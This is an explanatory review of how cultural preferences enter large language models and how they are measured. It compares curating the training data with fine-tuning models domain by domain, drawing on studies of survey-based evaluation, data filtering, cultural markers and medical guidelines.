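# Correcting cultural preferences in language models: curating the training data or fine-tuning domain by domain

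## How cultural preferences enter a model and how they are measured

A large language model learns patterns from a very large collection of text and uses them to answer people's requests. Companies offer the same model in many countries, and many requests have no single answer that is right in all of them. For example, some readers would expect an answer to "What values shape family life?" to discuss duty to parents and grandparents, while others would expect it to discuss independence and equal partnership. The question doesn't name a country, so any answer favors some traditions over others. Even an answer that lists several traditions puts one first and leaves out most of the world's.

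Cultural preference is a model's tendency to choose some cultures' examples, norms or values over others' when several cultures' answers would be acceptable. Researchers disagree about how to correct it. Some want to change the data that every general model learns from. Others would keep the general model as it is and fine-tune versions of it for the subjects, uses or populations where the preference does harm. A third group wants one model that adapts to context. Much of the disagreement depends on how a preference gets into a model and whether anyone can measure it well enough to tell if a correction has worked.

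### Knowing about a culture and defaulting to it

Cultural knowledge, meaning the facts a model can state about a culture, is different from preference. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, which is correct there. The model had the fact but used it only when the question named the country.

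A simple formula helps to keep the two apart. The chance of a particular answer is a sum over cultures:

P(answer | request) = Σ P(culture | request) × P(answer | culture, request)

The first factor, preference, is how likely the model is to assume a given culture. The second is how good the answer is once the culture is fixed, which depends on knowledge. Naming Japan in the request pushes the first factor towards 1 for Japan and leaves the second unchanged. This is a simplification, because a model does not pick a culture as a separate step, but it shows why teaching a model more facts about Japan might not change the culture it assumes by default.

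Veselovsky and colleagues tested seven models on questions with one American and one local option, in languages including Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. They compared accuracy on English questions that stated where the user lived with accuracy on translated questions that did not. The gap was usually above 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 points for Aya-8B, a small multilingual model, in Bengali. It was smaller in larger models, falling from 37 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that make up a model) to 20 points for the version with 70 billion. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed much of the gap.

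However, the comparison changes both the language and the mention of a country, so some of the Bengali gap may simply reflect poor Bengali. To separate these effects, *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tests about 80 models on both culture-specific and culture-neutral questions, in English and in local languages, across 13 places. After adjusting for models' weaker skill in the local language, it finds that they nearly always access local knowledge better in that language than in English. A bad answer in a local language can therefore come from missing facts, weak language skill or a default to a foreign culture, and each would need a different remedy.

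The largest recent test of the default itself is LocQA, introduced in *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026). It put 44 questions, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", to 32 models in 12 languages without naming a place. In the languages other than English, the United States answer appeared in 50% of responses. Coincidence would produce 26%, since some local answers match the American one (Indonesia and the United States share a drinking age, for instance). The excess ranged from roughly zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4. Most of the excess was fairly mild. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the right local answer and unnecessarily added the American one, while in 6.5% the American answer replaced the local one.

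Models sometimes gave the American answer even when the question named another place. Among models that got more than 70% of such questions right, the American answer made up a larger share of the errors in the more accurate ones. LocQA covers facts like dates and voltages, and its creators make no claim about moral values.

### Who chooses the data

Training usually has three stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual public sources as Wikipedia and cleaned-up copies of web archives, such as mC4 and CulturaX. Most of the people who wrote those pages weren't writing them to train a model. The developer's engineers decide which pages to keep and how much weight to give each language. A preference can enter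 at this stage without anyone intending it. If most of the English pages about family life describe American homes, a model continuing an English text about family life will most likely describe an American home.

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), usually the next stage, trains it on example requests paired with good answers. This dataset is far smaller than the pretraining data, and the developer controls it much more closely. Staff, contractors, volunteers and, increasingly, other language models write the examples. Pawar and colleagues describe several pipelines for producing these examples, including one that expands survey questions into training examples and one that adapts English common-sense questions for Indonesian and Sundanese settings. When a model writes the examples, it can pass its own preferences to the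 next model without anyone in, say, Jakarta or Lagos checking them.

Preference optimisation then trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, so that it favours the better kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first uses the marks to train a separate scoring model, which then guides the main one. Direct preference optimisation skips the scoring model and adjusts the main model on the pairs themselves. In both methods, the developer writes the instructions and picks the people (or the judge model) who do the marking. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, argue that these marks inevitably reflect the annotators' cultural backgrounds. This seems likely, since an annotator in Ohio who compares two fluent answers about family life may well mark the familiar one as more helpful without noticing that this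 is a cultural judgement.

Data curation means choosing, balancing, commissioning or labelling training data for the general model, and it can happen at any of these stages. A curator might add Indonesian web text to the pretraining collection, commission SFT examples from Nigerian writers or recruit annotators from more countries. Domain correction trains an existing model further to change its behaviour in one subject or use, or for one population. It often uses SFT or preference pairs too, so the distinction is whether the new data shapes the general model that everyone uses or a later version with a narrower purpose.

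Strictly, a "domain" is a subject or use, such as medicine, law or creative writing, but some researchers also use the word for a population, such as Korean users. A correction aimed at a country or people is better described as culture-specific. The two kinds of correction can have different requirements, since one for medicine has to serve patients from many cultures, while one for Korea has to work across many subjects.

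Many domain corrections use an adapter, a small set of added weights that developers train while the original model stays frozen. The most common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model stores much of what it has learned in large grids of numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, B and A, to such a grid, W, so that an input x produces Wx + BAx instead of Wx. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Training an adapter therefore takes fewer computing resources, and a developer can keep several adapters for one model and swap them. Although W stays the same, an adapter that is switched on can change the model's behaviour on any subject, because BAx enters the calculation for every request.

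### Counting countries and comparing survey answers

Cultural skew is the gap between a model's cultural preferences and a stated reference, such as an even spread across countries or a population's survey answers. Researchers measure skew differently depending on which of these two references they use.

The first style counts the countries mentioned in a model's answers. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) applies it to the family-life question and 1,319 others. The study told each model to choose a place and used a second model to list the places in the answer. It reports raw counts, the number of distinct countries (diversity), and how evenly the mentions are spread across countries (entropy, scaled so that 1 means perfectly even and 0 means every mention is of one country). Diversity can be high while entropy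 is low, as when a model mentions 150 countries but 140 of them only once.

Counting how often a model mentions each country is easy to understand and works on free text, but the counts have to be compared with some baseline, and the data can't settle which baseline is fairest. An even spread across countries gives Iceland as many mentions as India, while a spread proportional to population gives Iceland almost none. Telling the model to choose a place also forces a decision that ordinary users would rarely ask for. Mentions also don't show which culture's values an answer reflects, since it can describe Japanese family customs accurately and still judge them by American standards.

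In the second style, researchers put survey questions to the model and compare its answers with people's. They most often use the World Values Survey, which has covered religion, family, politics and trust in national samples since 1981. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, included 93,728 people in 64 countries. Researchers put a question in the prompt, sometimes with a description of the person to imitate, and ask the model to choose one of the listed options. They repeat this many times, or read the model's probabilities directly, to get a distribution of answers to compare with the human one.

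One common way to compare the two distributions is the normalised Wasserstein distance, which Czolgowski and Iyasele use in their study of fine-tuning on survey personas. It adds up the absolute differences between the two cumulative distributions (the running totals from the first option to the last) and divides by the number of options minus one. The result runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions piled up at opposite ends of the scale. Here is a case with four options, from "very important" to "not at all important":

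| Option | People | Model | People, running total | Model, running total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The differences add up to 1.0, and 1.0 divided by 3 is 0.33. This means the model's answers are on average one step too far along a three-step scale. The measure suits ordered answers because the score increases with the distance between them. If everyone in a country chose option 1, a model that always chose option 2 would score 0.33 and one that always chose option 4 would score 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another popular measure, ignores the order of the options and would not distinguish between the two models.

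The same distance can reflect different kinds of error. Suppose people split evenly between options 1 and 4 while the model splits evenly between 2 and 3. The distance is again 0.33 and the averages match exactly, but the model has missed a deep disagreement and put everyone in the moderate middle. This happens in practice. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers on behalf of different countries were close together and near the middle of almost every scale. Such a model will seem to represent a country well if people there hold middling views, regardless of what it has learned about the country.

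The choice of formula also affects the result. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists about eight ways earlier studies compared answers and tests two of them, mean squared difference and Kullback–Leibler divergence, on four small open models. The two measures correlated at only 0.47, so a model can look close to a population on one and distant on the other.

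### How far the survey answers move

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, made the best-known case against reading too much into survey scores. They put 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and varied the presentation without changing what the questions meant. In one test they reversed the order of the options, and in another they asked for the text of the chosen option instead of its number. The resulting shifts were often larger than the standard deviation of the differences between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

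They found similar problems with a less direct test, in which models compared job applicants' cover letters rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. The results changed when they asked the model for reasons before its rating, and when they cast it as a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited an earlier finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. They also got a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale that forced a choice, but when they added a neutral fifth option, GPT-4o chose it every time. They interpreted the ranking as a product of the format. Another possibility is that GPT-4o's training taught it to avoid such questions by choosing the neutral option. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that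 direct survey questions often draw neutral or safety-minded answers, and uses forced choices for that reason. The experiment doesn't show whether the forced choice created a preference or the neutral option concealed one.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, followed up by trying to separate the sources of instability in twelve models. They used ten questions that place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which has one axis from survival to self-expression values and another from traditional to secular values. For each model and question, they added the spread across repeated runs to the spread across 30 differently worded system prompts (the background instructions placed before a question), then divided the sum by the spread between models. This sum exceeded the spread between models in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Switching from a neutral to a friendly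 or combative tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, about the distance between some countries, but hardly moved Qwen2.5-3B.

Their ratio divides by the spread between models, so a question on which all twelve models agree can look unreliable even when each model answers steadily. Conversely, the question on homosexuality looked reliable overall, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer under 25 of 29 rewordings, with a spread of about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. Some models also refused questions, including Llama 3.1 8B, which did not answer those on homosexuality and abortion, two of the items that best separate cultures.

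Every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including models from China, was in the self-expressive half, where earlier work had put GPT models. The general direction of the skew seems reliable, at least for questions in English, but the exact coordinates do not.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) suggests that a model's questionnaire scores can reflect a habit of choosing certain numbers regardless of an item's content. Personality questionnaires contain items worded in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, so a respondent who gives 4 out of 5 to both is showing a habit of choosing high numbers rather than a level of anxiety. Across 56 models, this kind of habit accounted for 81–90%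 of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. It was weaker in more capable models but did not disappear. These percentages come from personality questions and can't be assumed to apply to cultural surveys, but the same habit could distort any survey whose items are mostly worded in the same direction.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which gave twenty models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices. Absolute scores varied a lot with the model's role. The models picked the secular or autonomy-minded option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour and 57% when acting for a user. But the models' rankings agreed well beyond chance across roles, themes, two languages and two temperature settings (temperature controls the randomness of the output). Claude Sonnet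 4.5 came first or second in every role, although models in the middle of the table sometimes moved ten places or more.

This is somewhat reassuring for anyone comparing models with each other, but less so for anyone judging which country a model most resembles. The researchers did not vary the wording or the order of the options. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify the secular or autonomy-minded option, it came second. A model that simply tended to pick the second option would therefore have ranked high under every condition, and the ranking would have looked stable without reflecting the model's cultural preferences.

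Comparing a model's answers to the same prompt before and after a correction cancels some of the noise, but not all of it. Further training on survey answers may change how the model responds to numbers and option order, as well as or instead of changing its values. A convincing test would repeat the comparison with the options reversed and the questions reworded. None of these studies covers the models that developers released in the autumn of 2026, which may well answer more consistently.

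### From survey answers to behaviour

Even perfectly consistent answers might be a poor guide to what a model does when someone asks it for help. Didenko and colleagues collect several discouraging results. In one earlier benchmark, the median rank correlation between models' answers to a values questionnaire and their free-text responses to situations was 0.04, close to zero. Another group found correlations below 0.3 between the values models expressed and their choices in a donation task.

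Researchers have responded with tests that ask models to make choices. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) first asks a model to state its inclination towards a value and then has it choose between two actions, across 12 countries and 11 social topics. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* turns a question about the importance of religion into a decision about workplace policy. It also tested the scenarios on people and found that, for most of the values tested, their direct survey answers predicted their scenario choices. Survey researchers rely on this link between stated values and choices in people, but it may be much weaker in models.

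Choosing between two written actions, like answering on a scale from 1 to 10, is still quite different from ordinary use, such as asking for a bedtime story or a second opinion on a diagnosis. A model could match Indonesian survey answers on the importance of family and still set every story in an American suburb. It could also match those answers badly and still give an Indonesian patient sound advice that takes the family's role into account. To find out whether a correction has improved a model's stories or medical advice, researchers have to collect examples and have people who know the culture read them.

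## The case for curating the training data

Supporters of data curation argue that preference optimisation can only favour answers the model can already produce. If its pretraining text had almost nothing on how families in rural Ethiopia arrange a funeral, training it on pairs of answers marked by preference won't supply the missing facts. Neither will a prompt telling it to answer as an Ethiopian would.

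Supporters of curation also point out that most companies build on a general model instead of training their own. A tutoring app, a clinic's chatbot and a writing assistant may all use the same model, and each starts with its defaults about which names, holidays and family arrangements are ordinary. A company might pay to fine-tune the model for medicine, where mistakes are dangerous, but companies are unlikely to do so for wedding toasts or household budget templates. Correcting the shared training data would affect those uses too.

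Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, make this argument most directly in *The Culture Funnel: You Can't Align What isn't in the Data* (2026). They object to the common practice of leaving the training data alone and trying to draw cultural behaviour out of a finished model, for example with carefully written prompts. That can only work if the model has already learned enough about the culture.

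Some curators want to rebalance the pretraining data. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), while some languages spoken by hundreds of millions of people in poorer countries have far less text online than their number of speakers would suggest. Other curators would leave pretraining as it is and rebalance the example answers and preference pairs used in later training. This is much cheaper, and it is the only realistic option for most universities and start-ups.

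The two approaches also fix different things. More pretraining text should mainly add to a model's cultural knowledge, while fine-tuning examples can change its preferences. Which approach would help more depends on the stage of training at which the skew arises.

### How much cultural content each stage contains

Sahu and colleagues sampled 5.6 million items from ten datasets and had Command A, one of Cohere's own models, label them. The labels recorded each item's subject, its task, any country the answer depended on, and whether it had cultural content. An item counted as cultural if it involved traditions, shared values, behaviour in a social situation or stereotypes. A catch-all category covered items that only touch on culture, such as a sum about the cost of an Indian wedding.

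Researchers found cultural content in 65% of the documents in CulturaX, a multilingual web collection they used to represent pretraining data. The share was 12% in Dolci Instruct, a set of supervised fine-tuning examples for the open model Olmo 3, and 18% in UltraFeedback, a set for preference optimisation. It was 0.8% in OpenThoughts, which developers use to train models to reason step by step.

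The researchers call this narrowing a funnel and attribute it mostly to subject matter. Mathematics makes up 42% of the Dolci items they tagged and 89% of OpenThoughts, but less than 0.1% of the CulturaX documents.

| Subject | CulturaX (pretraining) | Dolci (SFT) | UltraFeedback (preferences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and arts | 88% | 49% | 36% |
| Social sciences | 87% | 39% | 32% |
| Law | 58% | 21% | 15% |
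| Finance | 51% | 7% | 6% |
| Medicine | 30% | 6% | 5% |
| Mathematics | 18% | 3% | 1% |
| All items, including other subjects | 65% | 12% | 18% |

The share also falls within each of these subjects. In medicine it drops from 30% to 6%, although cultures differ on matters such as who should hear a diagnosis first. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that these drops matter about as much as the shift towards mathematics. CulturaX's total would be about 26% if only its share within each subject changed to match Dolci's, and about 35% if only its mix of subjects did. Cutting back on mathematics alone would therefore recover only part of the difference.

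The decline is also less steady than the researchers suggest. They write that alignment data contains less cultural content than SFT data, but UltraFeedback's overall share is higher than Dolci's. Their description does hold within the subjects in the table, and Dolci's total is lower mainly because so much of it is mathematics. Different groups made these datasets for different purposes, so the figures don't show how the cultural share changes during the training of any one model. CulturaX consists almost entirely of ordinary web pages, whereas developers often add code and mathematics to their pretraining data, as the developers of the open model *Apertus* (2025) did. A full pretraining mix would probably have a lower cultural share than 65%.

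Some of the fall within subjects may come from the labelling. Sahu and colleagues tagged whole documents from CulturaX but only the user's side of the later datasets, and a long web page is much more likely to mention a local custom than a one-line request. They assumed that a cultural prompt would get a cultural answer and called their figures an optimistic estimate. However, a prompt with no cultural content, such as "What values shape family life?", can get a very cultural answer. Tagging only the prompts misses such examples, which are the most likely to set a default.

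The labels are noisy. Three people labelled 100 prompts in each of several languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, their agreement with each other on culture ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, depending on the language. Command A's agreement with their majority label ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi. Agreement on places was higher, mostly above 0.7. The instructions also made some odd distinctions. They did not count "Tell me about Mount Everest" as cultural, but they did count a request to translate a book passage from Russian to Korean, so about 95% of all translation items were labelled cultural.

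Labelling errors of this size could easily explain the gap between 12% and 18%, but they can't plausibly explain the one between 65% and 0.8%. It is harder to say what the share should be. Two-thirds of SFT examples don't need to be cultural, and a set for teaching mathematics has good reason to contain very little culture. One possible yardstick is what people ask for. In ShareLM, a collection of conversations that users of AI systems chose to donate, 24% of the items had cultural content, twice the share in Dolci.

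Sahu and colleagues also surveyed 81 people, who wanted better cultural awareness most in creative writing, translation and messages. More than half of those who gave a location lived in Canada or the United States, so the survey is weak evidence of what people elsewhere want.

### More languages, more places

Sahu and colleagues tested whether adding languages makes a dataset more culturally varied. They started with the English part of each dataset and added the other languages one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. The number of places kept rising, but the proportion of cultural text soon levelled off. A developer who adds Amharic pages will get more text about Ethiopia, but not necessarily a higher proportion of cultural text. If the new pages are translations from English, they may not add places either.

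A few countries also dominate the cultural items. India came first in both CulturaX and Dolci. In CulturaX, the top 50 places included only one country from Africa, one from South America and one from North America. The researchers drew equal samples from every language except English, so India's many languages may have raised its ranking there.

The same thing happens within languages. Of the cultural items in Portuguese that were tied to a place, 74% concerned Brazil and 11% Portugal. The United States, Spain and France came next, so Angola and Mozambique ranked below three countries where Portuguese is not the main language. In Spanish, 32% concerned Spain and 13% Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. A model could therefore get better at Spanish while becoming more likely to assume that a Spanish speaker lives in Spain.

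These findings partly conflict with the study's subtitle. If 65% of the web pages have cultural content, the data contains a good deal of culture, at least for countries with plenty of text. Changing the data used after pretraining makes more sense when a model has the facts but doesn't use them by default, as happened with GPT-4o and Japanese pumpkins. The case for changing pretraining is stronger for places like Mozambique, where the facts may be missing.

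### Training on cultural examples and training with markers

Sahu and colleagues ran two experiments on Tiny Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere with 3.35 billion parameters. They first translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into the model's 66 other languages, which gave them a training set of about 3.1 million examples.

The first experiment started with Tiny Aya Global, a version that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and trained it further on only the examples with a cultural label. These made up 15% of the dataset, or about 475,000 examples. If a shortage of cultural examples is the problem, more training on them should help.

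In the second, the researchers started from the pretrained version and trained it on the whole set, once unchanged and once with cultural markers, which are labels that state an example's culture category, place, subject, task or language. They put the markers after the prompt and again before the answer, so the model learned to write them before answering. They removed all the markers from half of the prompts and dropped others at random, so that the model would not depend on users supplying them. The markers make it easier to connect a piece of text with the setting where it applies, but they add no new cultural text.

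The table gives average accuracy in percent, and changes in percentage points.

| Test | Tiny Aya Global | Change after training on cultural examples | Pretrained version after SFT without markers | Change with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (is this behaviour acceptable in this country?) | 70.8 | +0.2 | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday facts about different countries) | 32.8 | −0.8 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
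| BBQ (avoiding stereotyped guesses) | 67.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 | +6.0 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 60.1 | −5.0 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
| GlobalMMLU-Lite (exam questions in several languages) | 53.5 | −1.6 | 44.9 | +2.3 |

Training on the cultural examples barely improved the model's scores on the cultural tests and made it worse at mathematics. The researchers call this disappointing and note that earlier studies had more success with data that people had compiled for the purpose. The translated prompts may partly explain the poor result. A question about Thanksgiving is still about Thanksgiving in Swahili, so the model mostly saw the same cultural content in 67 languages. The experiment shows that filtering an ordinary dataset works poorly, but it provides little evidence about whether adding examples from other cultures would work.

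The effect also varied around the average. On NormAd in English, the same training raised accuracy from 74.3% to 77.7%. Across languages, accuracy rose by about 4 points on questions about Africa and fell by about 5 on those about West Asia. These results come from single runs, so some of the differences are probably noise.

The markers did much better. NormAd scores rose in all six world regions, from about 5 points in Africa to 11 in Asia-Pacific, with no loss in mathematics. The model with markers beat Tiny Aya Global on NormAd, although Cohere trained that version on a larger and more carefully chosen mix, but the model with markers was about 20 points behind on BBQ.

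There are three reasons for caution. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the markers lowered accuracy on NormAd from 68.6% to 64.7% instead of raising it. This matters because many people now use models that reason before they answer. The markers also covered subject and task as well as culture, so the cultural label may not account for the whole gain. Finally, scores on BLEnD, which tests factual knowledge, fell slightly. That makes sense if markers help a model apply what it knows without teaching it anything new, but then they can't resolve the complaint in the study's subtitle.

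In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tried a similar idea in pretraining. They trained models from scratch on English-language news from four continents, with each article's web address, country and continent at the top. Comparison models read the same articles without these labels. They then tested both kinds of model on questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?" They told the models which country applied, then changed the country and checked whether the models' preference moved towards the right answer for the new country.

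The models with 1 billion parameters moved correctly on 6.0% of the pairs when trained without labels and 7.8% when trained with them. Those with 3 billion did so on 21.4% and 24.1%. The labels helped at both sizes, but tripling the size of the model helped far more. Larger models may pick up much of this information without labels, so it is hard to predict how much the method would help a leading commercial model. At 1 billion parameters, labels also made a single model trained on all four continents better at predicting unseen news from each of them.

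### Which pages get through the filters

Curation can also mean changing what developers discard. They discard most of the web before pretraining, usually with a series of automatic filters. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, reproduced one well-known series and found that it kept 2.1% of the raw text. Some filters remove pages in the wrong language, others remove offensive pages, and "quality" classifiers score each page by its resemblance to text that somebody considered good. Every filter of this kind favours some writers over others, intentionally or not.

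Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page for *AboutMe*, the largest study of whose websites filters remove. They used the "about" pages to work out where the owners were, then ran ten filters on the sites. Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. One English-detection program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, even though all the pages were mainly in English. Local names sometimes confused such programs, and some of the pages mixed English with another language.

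Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's filter scores and its economic output. The 2026 review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites earlier evidence that quality classifiers trained on Wikipedia and similar text favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. The two findings are compatible because the earlier evidence came from school newspapers and concerns differences between communities, which may not show up in a comparison of whole countries.

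Newer classifiers look for "educational" text, but they also respond to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their content. All three classifiers they tested scored the new versions higher, and between 5% and 7% of the pages went from failing to passing. They didn't compare countries, but the result suggests one way a filter could affect cultures unequally. A grandmother's account of how her village celebrates a harvest may score lower than an encyclopaedia entry on the same festival.

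Filters for offensive text can differ widely in how much they flag. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four of them on English sentences from the web. Among the sentences about Central America that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 99%, while two trained classifiers flagged 8% and 0.4%. A developer's choice of filter could therefore decide whether a particular sentence stays in the training data. These figures don't measure how often text about Central America gets removed, because they leave out the sentences that passed every filter.

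Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure for ordinary web text could be quite different.

Developers may also have a reason to remove local text. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, a study from Amazon, scored English web pages from "highly localized", such as regional news and descriptions of festivals, to "completely universal", such as mathematics. Models trained only on the universal pages did better on mathematics and coding tests and slightly worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge that includes law and history. A company that competes mainly on mathematics and coding could find this trade-off worthwhile. But developers could instead use the same score to find local pages, as Varshney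 and colleagues suggest for languages other than English.

Developers can miss the harm a filter does if they judge it only by Western-centred tests. *FineVision* (2025) cites a study of models trained on captioned pictures, in which keeping only English captions improved scores on such tests but weakened the models' understanding of other cultures.

Mohri and colleagues found that sufficiently large models, if trained for long enough, did better with raw web text as training data than with any of five filtered versions. Even the text that a filter for English would have removed was worth keeping, although the researchers evaluated the models on English text. But their experiments used small samples. They estimate that for a full copy of the web, dropping the filters might start to improve results at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, so developers with less computing power still have good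 reason to filter.

For Arabic, the evidence favours a strict quality filter. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compared two quality classifiers, and the stricter one led to the more accurate model although it kept about a fifth less text. The paper measured accuracy on ten benchmarks, which doesn't show whose customs the model describes by default.

A sensible compromise would be to set filters separately for each language. *propella-1* (2026) examined web text in six European languages and found considerable differences in quality and in how commercial the pages were, so a single cut-off could be too strict for one language and too lenient for another. Adjusting a cut-off also takes less work than most other forms of curation, because the text already exists.

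### Asking people to write the data

Where the text doesn't exist, someone has to write it. The best-known example is the Aya Dataset, for which volunteers around the world wrote prompts and answers in their own languages. One prompt is about the festival of Baisakh Purnima and why people visit Lumbini, the birthplace of the Buddha. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 68% of the Aya prompts that they tagged. In PRISM, a much smaller set of conversations with people from many countries, the share was 50%.

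The sample of Dolci was about eleven times as large as the sample of Aya but had only twice as many cultural prompts. A fairly small project can therefore add substantially to the supply of cultural examples. It can also produce questions that translated English data is unlikely to contain, since someone in Ohio, for example, is unlikely to ask about Lumbini.

The evidence that such data changes a finished model is thinner. Sahu and colleagues didn't compare a model trained on Aya with one trained on Dolci, which would have been the natural test. *Alignment Debt* (2025) cites a study in which fine-tuning on culturally relevant data improved multilingual models by only a few percentage points and left a large gap between English and other languages. Volunteers also tend to have internet access and spare time, and they may not share their neighbours' views.

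### Cost, scarce text and closed datasets

The most obvious objection to curation is its cost. In *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a shorter Cohere Labs post for general readers, the researchers acknowledge that community-written data is expensive and hard to collect for every subject, task and place. This is partly why they turned to markers, which a model can add automatically to a developer's existing data. They have also released their tagged dataset so that others don't have to repeat the labelling. Supporters of curation can add that the developer of a general model pays for it once, whereas a company that corrects the model separately for medicine, law and creative writing pays each time.

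Scarce text is a harder problem. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) describes a pretraining collection for South Africa's eleven official written languages. The team tried limiting English to make the collection more balanced, but kept the natural proportions because they couldn't spare the usable text. If a language has very little text, a developer can balance it against English only by discarding most of the English or by repeating the same text many times.

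The World Bank proposes paying for more text in such languages and for local AI development. That would take years, but the text would remain available for training every later model. The added text wouldn't be guaranteed to change the models' values, since text in a local language can still express foreign values.

The last objection is that outsiders can't confirm a company's claim to have rebalanced its data, because companies rarely disclose what they train their models on. Sahu and colleagues admit that their study of public datasets may not apply to commercial ones.

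Open models offer a partial answer. The developers of Apertus have documented their datasets and filters, and *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a search engine for the model's training text. A researcher in Maputo could use a tool like this to look for Mozambican holidays. Critics can also see from the documentation that Apertus's English data includes pages chosen by an "educational" classifier, which has the bias towards Wikipedia's style that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found. With closed models, outsiders can only test the answers and guess at the training data.

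## The case for correcting models domain by domain

A hospital that builds a chatbot on a commercial model can't change the model's training data, but it can often fine-tune a version for its own patients. Supporters of domain correction think fine-tuning is the right stage to fix a cultural preference even if the training data could be changed. In their view, whether an answer is good depends on who is asking, where they live and what they will do with it.

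Medicine has plenty of examples. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) compares guidelines for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Doctors in the United States and in German-speaking countries can read the same research, and both try to identify patients with a high risk of fractures. But the American guideline combines bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while the tool in German-speaking countries uses more than 50. An answer based on the American guideline is therefore less useful in German-speaking countries, even though it is correct in the United States.

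A single standard can also penalise good local answers. Bui and colleagues describe a study that used HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, to score a chatbot that gives Indian women information about sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot lost marks because its dietary advice, which suited India, didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States, and because its breastfeeding advice left out US federal law. The study did not check whether the answers helped the women, but a developer who tuned a general model to score well on this benchmark could easily make it worse for them.

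Supporters of fine-tuning also argue that most of the serious harm comes from a few uses that developers can identify in advance. Medical advice that ignores how a family makes decisions, for example, could lead a patient to put off treatment. Supporters of curation point out that companies may never pay to correct wedding toasts, but a toast that sounds American does little damage.

A narrow task is also easier to judge. A nurse in Lima can tell whether an answer would suit her patients, but hardly anyone could say how much of a pretraining collection should be about Peru. Fine-tuning may take hours, while training a new general model takes months. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes methods like LoRA as the practical standard for such work.

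### Standards that depend on the role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives this position a philosophical basis. Developers usually try to make a model's behaviour match people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences change over time, depend on context and come from more basic values. They argue that an AI system should instead meet the standards that suit its social role, much as people hold a judge and a friend to different standards.

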